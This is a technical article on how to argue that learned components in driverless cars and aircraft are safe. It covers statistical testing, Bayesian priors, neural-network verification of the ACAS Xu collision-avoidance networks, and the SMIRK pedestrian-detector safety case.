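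Both numbers in that multiplication need evidence. The frequency of people running out has to be measured on real streets, and an error of a factor of ten there makes the result wrong by the same factor. The 20 in a million is harder to defend, because it assumes that simulated camera images cause the software to fail exactly as often as real ones do. The developer could check this with a dummy on a test track, but if the real car passed 300 staged runs without a failure, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate would still be 1 per cent. The track tests would then be compatible with up to 10 collisions per 100 million miles, 500 times the simulated figure.

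The developer can learn more by comparing measurements as well as passes and failures. If the distance at which the car detects the dummy closely matches the simulator's prediction on all 300 runs, in varied light and weather, that is much stronger evidence for the simulator than 300 passes. But it covers only the kinds of event that somebody thought to stage. Before simulated miles can count towards a failure rate, the safety case needs a claim about how often each scenario occurs, and another that the simulator reproduces the car's failures as well as its successes. Salako and Muhammad cite researchers who want a firmer statistical basis for such testing, including for claims about how faithful the simulation is.

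### Conservative Bayesian inference

The analysis so far has left out what the developer already knows about the car from designing it, reviewing it and testing its parts. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with test results. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as the results come in. But few engineers can justify a whole distribution. Strigini complains that the usual advice is to pick a convenient mathematical curve, which forces engineers to pretend to know more than they do and can make the result seriously optimistic.

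He and his colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. The engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate.
2. Many different priors fit that statement.
3. For a given number of death-free miles, the analyst finds the prior that leaves the least confidence in the claim.
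4. The safety case uses that lowest figure.

One claim to test is that the car is at least as safe as a human. In the worst case, the engineers' 90 per cent probability is all on a failure rate of exactly one hundredth of the human rate. The other 10 per cent is on a rate just above the human rate, where a car that misses the target is hardest to tell from a good one. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1. Each failure-free mile raises them slightly, because a good car is more likely to complete it. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(0.99pn), where p is the human rate per mile. The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, which takes 69 million failure-free miles.

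| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

With 90 per cent prior confidence, the developer needs a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's miles, the same saving that Strigini reports. At 50 per cent there is practically no saving, and at 10 per cent the developer needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock asked for. In the last row the confidence comes entirely from the prior, so a regulator would want to know where the 95 per cent came from.

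### Bootstrapping

Even a quarter of the miles is a lot of driving to finish before anyone may use the car. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest requiring less assurance at first. An aircraft system may need assurance for 10^9 hours over the life of the fleet, but only a few copies fly in the first year, and 10^5 hours might cover them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers are 95 per cent confident that the system contains no faults, n hours without failure justify a prediction of about 10n more, so 10^4 hours of testing would be enough for the first year.

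If the first year's flying goes well, it then serves as the test for the second. The record grows from 10,000 hours to 110,000, which supports another 1.1 million. This process, called bootstrapping, multiplies the total by eleven each round, so the total passes a billion hours after five rounds. Strigini describes a more cautious version for cars, in which each clean vehicle-year supports five more, so one becomes six and six become 36.

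The tenfold gain is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a system has no faults must already be at least 95 per cent sure, before any testing, that no fault will ever make it fail. In the worst case, n hours of testing without a failure raise that confidence to about 96 per cent for the next 10n hours. The testing mostly protects against the possibility that the engineers were wrong to think the system had no faults.

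Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence, as theirs does, but points out that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. They agree, but argue that the extra risk is ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable from the first day and falls as the record grows.

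That is a fair answer if the prior confidence is sound. If it is not, the cars could injure or kill people in their first year, including pedestrians who never agreed to be early users. Strigini acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee a death rate of 10^-8 per mile over the whole life of a fleet, and that the manufacturer still risks being badly wrong and having to recall every car.

A failure along the way doesn't have to stop the process. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the vehicles keep operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But each repair changes the system, so developers have to justify again why the hours logged before it should count.

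### Where the prior confidence would come from

In conventional software, the 95 per cent comes from people who have checked the requirements, design and code and understand why the program behaves as it does. Bloomfield and Rushby find that this understanding is missing for learned components. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues also find it hard to gather the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods need, partly because a tiny change to an image can change the network's output.

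A high score on a test set is weak evidence that failures are rare enough. Zhao and colleagues note that test sets rarely match the operational profile. Even if one did, a network that got all of 10,000 randomly drawn images right would have a zero-failure bound of 3 errors in 10,000, and a car's cameras produce that many images within minutes. A safety case for driverless cars also cannot use the strongest kind of prior, which is some confidence that the system has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* assumes a failure rate above zero for these cars because their software has already contributed to deaths.

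*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore bases the prior confidence on a separate, simpler safety system of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby favour. If that system can prevent accidents by itself and contains no learned components, engineers can have strong confidence in it before the first test drive, and they need much less evidence about the learned driver. This would not be enough for the most extreme targets. City streets are also very complex, and Strigini warns that such a system is less likely to be perfect the more complex its surroundings are.

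## What can be proved about a small neural network?

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every input in a stated range without statistics about how often each one occurs. Engineers can now produce such proofs for small neural networks. The standard example is a set of networks that generate turning instructions for an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes close.

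### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's last advisory. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

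The developers originally stored the answers in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks taking up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until separation is lost. It takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores every advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers, which is tiny by current standards.

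A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives an answer for every point between them. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these tests cannot rule out faulty advice at points the simulations missed.

### How a proof works

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a toy network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two such units:

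y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose that the output must never exceed 0.6. The quickest way to check is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. The first unit lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. The output is the first minus the second, so it must lie between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct, but they can't show that the output stays within 0.6, because the upper bound is 1. They are too wide because the method treats the units as independent, although both receive the same x. An output of −0.5, for example, would require x to be 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second.

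Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

| Case | First unit | Second unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x, so between 0 and 0.5 |
| x from 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | exactly 0.5 |

So y always lies between 0 and 0.5, and the requirement holds for every x in the range. If the requirement were that y stays below 0.4, the same analysis would produce a counterexample, such as x = 0.45.

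Once every unit is known to be on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero), the network becomes a linear formula, whose largest value over a range of inputs is easy to find. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases to check, so 300 units could mean 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method for such problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

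But most cases never need checking. In the toy network, x is never negative, so the first unit can't be off and only the second needed a split. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, relies heavily on skipping cases. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first lets units break the ReLU rule. It then repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only if five repairs haven't settled it. Each split also narrows the range of values other units can take. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

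### What Reluplex found in 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. These six cover the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
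| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the fourth row came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating their last advice, which may lead them to keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour was judged acceptable. A counterexample proves only that the network and the property disagree, so an engineer still has to decide which of them is wrong.

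The proved properties are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. The first row covers only aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, almost head-on, and both flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds, the distance between them would shrink from 1,800 to 1,500 feet in less than a sixth of a second. The proof doesn't cover an intruder 2,000 feet away, which would need a separate property.

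### Where the tools stand in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, including the strong-turn property that Reluplex had failed to settle, with less than two minutes allowed for each check. The property being checked held in 139 cases and was violated in 47. Not all of these violations should be counted as faults, because the competition applies four of the properties to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had left out.

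ACAS Xu is now one of the easier problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did as follows on four of the benchmarks:

| Network | Adjustable parameters | Inputs that vary | Kind of property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Right advice in a stated region | 186 of 186 |
| Wear predictor for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Estimate stays in range, or moves the right way as readings change | 62 of 62 |
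| Generator of road images, joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Estimated distance matches the requested one | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The generator is the largest network in the table, but only five numbers vary at its input, and the tools also had more time to work on it. The image classifiers are smaller but harder, partly because all 3,072 colour values can change at once and partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, left out the easiest cases. The competition also includes a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, so a claim to have verified a network of that size could describe a very small achievement.

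### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate, an early prototype that came last, gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

These counts probably miss some errors, because for most problems the organisers don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that causes it, and anyone can run the network on that input. A tool that claims the property holds doesn't have to supply anything so easy to check, so if every tool wrongly reported that a property held, nobody would notice. Some benchmarks now have known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch such mistakes. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually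 to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check.

A safety case that relies on a verifier therefore needs evidence about the verifier too. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second in the competition and gave no incorrect answers on the organisers' count. That is a good record, but a regulator would presumably want more than a competition score before trusting the tool's proofs about an aircraft.

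Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold exactly when the network runs. Many verifiers model the network with real numbers, while a computer stores each number to a limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Two chips that run the same network but add its numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores, and near a decision boundary they might give different advice.

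The organisers deal with this by running every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the network's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to refute another tool's proof. This makes the scoring repeatable, but it doesn't show what would happen on an aircraft's own computer.

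Reluplex also had a rounding problem. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers and corrected the calculation whenever the accumulated error grew too large. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee sound results. One remedy is to prove more than is needed, for instance that the right advisory wins by a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but this requires working out how large that error can be.

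### From the network to the aircraft

Even if the verifier is right and rounding causes no trouble, the aircraft can still crash. In the head-on property, for example, two aircraft that start 1,800 feet apart at the same height meet in about 0.93 seconds at the lowest speeds the property covers. If the network advises a strong turn and the aircraft obeys instantly, it moves about 22 feet sideways in that time, so the two may collide even though the network has satisfied the property.

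What matters is whether the network gave good advice earlier, and kept giving it as the aircraft moved. Each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next set of inputs. A network could even switch between left and right every second, with each advisory defensible by itself, and the aircraft would fly nearly straight on. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the closed loop of network and aircraft together. One common approach is to follow whole regions of possible situations:

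1. Start with a range of positions, headings and speeds for both aircraft.
2. Find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in that range.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate where each advisory could take the aircraft by the next time step.
4. Repeat from the new range, and check at every step that it contains no collision.

The ranges tend to grow for the same reason that interval arithmetic gave −0.5 to 1 in the toy network. After enough steps they may include collisions that could never happen, in which case the proof fails even though the aircraft is safe. A successful proof holds only under its assumptions about how the intruder behaves, how long the aircraft takes to start turning and how accurate its sensors are. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

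The competition now includes some problems about control loops, but the systems are simple. One concerns the stability of a small drone that moves in two dimensions. To make the problem manageable, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the drone's physics. The proof applies to the imitated physics, so a safety case would need separate evidence that the real drone flies the same way.

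### Why the proofs stop at the camera

ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so an engineer can write down what "straight ahead and approaching" means. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of the pixels a camera produces, so the verifier has no specification to check a pedestrian-detection network against.

Researchers usually prove something else about image networks, called local robustness. Take an image x that the network labels correctly, and a small number ε. The network is robust at x if it gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies

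|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

This property matters because changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image (an adversarial example). A robustness proof shows that no change up to size ε can cause this error for one particular image.

Even this takes a lot of computation. The 2026 competition drew some of its problems from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of these networks labels 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2/255, less than 1 per cent of the full range. It reached the time limit of about 17 minutes per image on another 6.6 per cent. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled only 57 per cent of images correctly, and the proved share was 35 per cent.

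A driverless car needs much more than this. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by far more than 8/255, and the proof no longer applies. Another benchmark in the competition tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre. A network that always outputs "no pedestrian" is robust on every image of an empty street. Robustness means only that the answer does not change, so a person has to supply the correct answer by labelling the original image.

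The road-image generator in the table avoids the need for the missing definition. It draws a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Since the requested distance is a number, a verifier can check whether the estimate is close to it. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and a real street may look different.

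Engineers can also specify what the rest of the car needs from perception. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe perception contracts, which set limits on the estimate for each true situation. When the car ahead is 30 metres away, for example, a contract might require an estimate between 28 and 32 metres. Engineers can then prove that the braking software is safe with any estimate inside the limits. Whether the camera software stays inside them is something they can check only on data. (Writing such requirements for a real pedestrian detector is a large job in its own right.)

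### Guarantees with a camera in the loop

Nobody can prove that a camera system is always right, so researchers have recently tried to bound how often it is wrong and use that bound to analyse the whole control loop. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested such a method on a synthetic route-following task and on the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the mountain car problem, one network estimates the car's position from images, and a second chooses whether to push left, push right or coast.

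The method has three stages. First, the researchers record many runs and measure how the position estimates relate to the true positions. They express each error probability as an interval, because a finite sample can't determine it exactly. For example, if the estimate was right in 950 of 1,000 images, the true rate is probably between about 93 and 97 per cent. Next, a program called a model checker finds the highest chance of failure that any combination of values inside those intervals allows. Finally, the researchers collect runs in a new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there also fall inside the intervals.

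The result is a guarantee with one probability inside another, such as "with 90 per cent confidence, the car in the new environment completes its task safely at least 95 per cent of the time" (the numbers are illustrative). This is less misleading than a guarantee that rests on the unstated assumption that the new environment is the same as the old one. If the developer chooses wider intervals, the new environment is more likely to fall within them, but the safety guarantee is weaker.

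The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion and the control rule are known exactly, and that the recorded runs are independent samples of the environment. In the mountain car, the controller also receives the car's true speed and only has to estimate its position. The guarantee cannot cover a new environment until somebody collects data there. Because the intervals come from counting, the zero-failure bound applies to them too. If 3,000 images from one position produced no errors, the error rate there could still be 1 in 1,000.

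*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies a related approach to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The perception network gives a set of possible positions large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. A runtime check then permits only actions that would be acceptable from every position in the set. This probability holds if the images used to set up the method are statistically interchangeable with those the aircraft meets later, which is hard to ensure because the aircraft's steering affects which images its camera records.

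Scarbro and colleagues also aim to guarantee safety for only one action at a time. After the chosen action, a safe way to continue should very probably still exist, assuming that perception makes no mistakes from then on. They prove a bound for whole journeys only for an aircraft whose perception is always perfect and which never runs out of permitted actions. Even that bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. If each step may carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, the upper limit on the total risk after 1,000 steps is 63 per cent. The true risk may be far lower, but the proof doesn't establish this.

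### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation authorities have not yet settled how to approve learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, developers provide evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing a companion process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models that finish learning before installation.

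The more harm a component's failure could cause, the more evidence it needs. Existing rules for aircraft software set levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Formal proofs can supply part of the evidence, and in 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using them for learned components. The wear predictor that Collins contributed to the competition estimates how much longer a part will last, mainly so that airlines can plan maintenance. It is presumably well below level A, since a mechanic can still inspect the part. A network that steers an aircraft away from a collision has no comparable check, and proofs about its advice in selected regions do not show that it would meet the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

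## What does a full safety argument for one learned detector contain?

Nobody can write a definition of "pedestrian" that a verifier could check, so developers of pedestrian detectors have to argue for safety mainly from data and tests. Few complete arguments of this kind are public. One is the safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking function that Borg and colleagues built in a Swedish research project so that they could publish the code, 185 gigabytes of images, the test results and the argument in full. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York.

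### One pedestrian on a country road

SMIRK assists a human driver, who remains responsible for the car. It works in five steps:

1. Radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to a collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data.
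4. A few hand-written rules catch absurdities, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If nothing has raised an objection, the car brakes with full force.

The detector in step 2 is YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf network with about 7.5 million parameters. Borg and colleagues considered formal proof too immature for a network this complex, so they relied on tests.

The operational design domain exists only in a commercial driving simulator. It is a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h and the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian appears, upright and moving in a straight line at a constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions to make a complete safety case feasible, and the case still has 34 items.

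SMIRK's developers do not claim that the detector would work on a real road, and they insist that it must never go into a real vehicle. The safety case also leaves out people sitting or lying on the road, deliberate attacks on the software, and other driver-assistance features that might share the sensors. It covers only pedestrian recognition, whereas a case for a whole vehicle would also have to cover the brakes, the radar and everything else.

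### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS divides the argument for a learned component into six stages, which developers work through alongside the development itself. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, provide a safety case pattern for each stage, meaning a reusable argument with blanks for the developer to fill in. For SMIRK, the stages look like this:

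| Stage | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the function and its domain; a hazard analysis | That the analysis found the hazards that matter and rated them correctly |
| 2. Requirements | Numerical limits on errors; a formal inspection by the project's partners | That a detector within these limits is safe enough |
| 3. Data | Three separate sets of images; automatic checks of distances, positions and colours | That the images cover the domain |
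| 4. Training | A log of design choices; the developers' own test results | That this network and these settings suit the task |
| 5. Verification | Results on images that the developers never used, from engineers who did not build the model | That the test images resemble those the car will meet |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole function in simulated scenarios; a log of known errors | That the scenarios represent real use, and that the response to errors is acceptable |

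The hazard analysis in the first stage identified two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. SMIRK therefore leaves the braking decision to the driver when an image looks unfamiliar. A driverless car has no driver to make that decision, so its developer would have to weigh the two hazards again.

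The second stage turns "brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" into numbers. Among other things, the detector must miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted image by image, and must correctly identify at least 93 per cent within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues based the 7 per cent on earlier research. They took the 93 per cent from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in feasibility and system tests that SMIRK worked with it. They did not derive either figure from an acceptable number of injured pedestrians. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a detector could meet both requirements and the safety case still wouldn't show how many people the car would hit.

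### Data in place of a definition

Paterson and colleagues explain that machine learning uses representative data in place of the detailed specification that engineers would write for conventional software. For example, thousands of images labelled "pedestrian" replace a definition of the word. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls such datasets an implicit specification.

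The difficulty begins before anyone collects images, because people cannot fully state what they want the machine to do. *The Safety of Autonomy A Systematic Approach* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A human driver fills in many details on the way, and an autonomous car has to make those decisions itself. Burton, Habli and Lawton (*Mind the Gaps*, 2019) use the term "semantic gap" for situations where the normal conditions for writing a complete specification are missing.

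Without a specification, nobody can check whether the data are complete. SMIRK requires its images to include every type of pedestrian in the domain. Borg and colleagues took the list of types from the simulator's catalogue, which offered eight suitable figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The images include all eight, so SMIRK meets the requirement, but only because the list and the images came from the same catalogue. No such catalogue exists for real streets. An engineer could add wheelchair users, people carrying ladders and children in costume, and no rule would determine when the list was complete.

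The mix of pedestrians is also a judgement. In Sweden, children and teenagers make up 23 per cent of the population but 12 per cent of pedestrians killed. Borg and colleagues made 12.5 per cent of their pedestrians children, roughly matching the deaths, and raised the share of women to reduce possible bias. Someone more worried about injuries than deaths would have included more children, since children and teenagers account for 27 per cent of all pedestrian accidents.

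The team used three figures for training, two for the developers' tests and the remaining three for verification: a woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker. Testing the network on unseen figures is stricter than testing it on new images of familiar ones. The verification set contains 208,884 images, but they show only three figures, so the sample size is three for judging whether the detector recognises kinds of people who were absent from training. Even if it recognised all three perfectly, its chance of failing on a fourth could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation also assumes that the three were a random sample of the people a car might meet, which they were not.

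### What the tests found

These are the main verification results, with and without the second network's check for unfamiliar images:

| Measure | Detector alone | With the check | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% | At least 93% |
| Misses within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | At most 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | At most 0.1% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | At most 1% or 3% (see below) |

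The detector alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the check to meet its requirements. (Some of these "false" detections were real pedestrians. An image counts as a false detection if the box that the network draws overlaps too little with the true one, which often happens with distant children.)

The last row has two limits because the published case is inconsistent. Its requirements allow up to 1 per cent of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, while its results tables allow up to 3 per cent. With the check switched on, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit.

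Borg and colleagues then tested the whole function in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. Both scenarios still counted as passes because the criterion was whether the car began to brake. That criterion is reasonable for testing the detector, but both scenarios would count as failures if the claim were that the car does not hit people.

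### The check for unfamiliar images

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses the part of the image around the detected object and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it learned to do this only on the training images, it should reconstruct familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction differs from the original by more than a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake.

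In the tests, the check rejected every cube, cone, sphere and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian, but it also rejected people. Within 50 metres, the number of images with missed pedestrians rose from 165 to 2,927, and 92 per cent of the additional misses involved the adult male figure. The only adult man in the verification set is a construction worker, whose clothes presumably looked unlike the casual and business clothes in the training images.

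Borg and colleagues don't report the miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres, but their tables allow an estimate. If he appeared in about a third of the close images, as the nearly equal totals for the three figures suggest, the rate was between 8 and 9 per cent. That would exceed the 7 per cent limit for him, although the average over all three figures was 3.2 per cent. The log of known errors lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and unreliable checks at close range, but not the construction worker. The car braked for him in all eight system tests in which he appeared (four scenarios, each repeated with slightly altered numbers). But if the check wrongly rejected him in 9 per cent of encounters, SMIRK would still pass eight independent tests in a row about 47 per cent of the time.

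A more basic weakness is that the check measures how well the autoencoder can redraw an image, not whether the detector's output for that image is correct. The autoencoder was so unreliable on close-up images that Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

Another approach is to monitor the conditions instead of the image. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed such a monitor for the object detector in a self-parking car. It uses measurements of light, rain, fog and speed to calculate how much confidence to place in the detector at that moment. The monitor could detect that the car has left its domain, but it would not help with an unusual-looking person in good weather. If software learns the boundaries of the domain from simulations, those boundaries also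 need review. One published rule, for driving above 57 km/h in heavy rain, puts the car inside its domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better.

### Ten chances to detect the same person

A limit of 7 per cent sounds alarming for a function that is meant to save lives. The usual defence is that a camera takes many images, and the detector needs to recognise the pedestrian in only some of them. SMIRK processes at least ten images a second. If each has an independent 7 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten images in a row is

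0.07¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹²

or about 3 in a trillion. But consecutive images show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. If the network misses her because of her coat, it will probably miss her again a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, it misses 7 per cent of people in every image and never misses anybody else. The chance of missing a pedestrian ten times in a row is then still 7 per cent.

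A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that the network always misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and misses the others at random about 6 per cent of the time, which again gives 7 per cent overall:

| Images in a row | All misses independent | 1% of people always missed | 7% of people always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 3 in a trillion | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 8 in a trillion trillion | 1% | 7% |

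All three detectors would get the same score in a test that counts single images. Over ten images, though, the second is more than three billion times as likely as the first to miss a person completely. Doubling the frame rate makes the first detector far safer on paper but barely helps the other two. Safety therefore depends on how many people the network misses persistently. A developer can estimate that number only by counting encounters with different people, and a faster camera does not add more encounters.

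SMIRK's results show how strong the correlation can be. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed the pedestrian in 210 of roughly 152,000 images. If those misses had been independent, about 3 of the five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but 201 did. With the check switched on, 3,499 sequences contained two or more misses, compared with about 560 expected if misses were independent.

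SMIRK's design can make this worse, because once its check has rejected an object, it treats that object as unfamiliar whatever later images show. If the check wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first image, nine more images cannot correct the error.

### The gap between the estimate and the road

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes in general terms what such a case lacks. The case needs the failure rate over the operational profile, but developers can only estimate this rate from a sample, often by treating every test image as equally likely. The assurance gap is the difference between the estimated and actual rates, and its size is unknown.

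In SMIRK's verification set, for instance, about half a per cent of the images show a pedestrian cut off by the edge of the picture. On its own, the detector missed 16 per cent of these. If such images made up a tenth of the images in use, they alone would produce a miss rate of 1.6 per cent, nine times the measured rate for all pedestrians within 50 metres.

Statistics can address only part of the gap. Tens of thousands of images are enough to measure the miss rate on similar images precisely, but the conclusion also depends on whether the images are relevant and complete, and on whether engineers understand what causes the failures. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* argues that the gap is especially sensitive to these deeper uncertainties. More images from the same simulator would not reduce them. The paper proposes combining measurements with qualitative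 arguments and continuing to refine both after the system enters service.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) compare AI-based systems with conventional safety-critical ones in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 symposium, and look for ways to give the AI-based systems a similar level of integrity. They propose extending conventional methods within a single framework, and claim only that this "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

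### Models that turn images into driving actions

SMIRK's detector performs one task, and its output is a box that anyone can compare with the pedestrian's true position. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a single model that takes in camera images and written instructions and produces both driving actions and a commentary on what the car is doing. Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for traditional learned components, such as image classifiers, and not for generative models.

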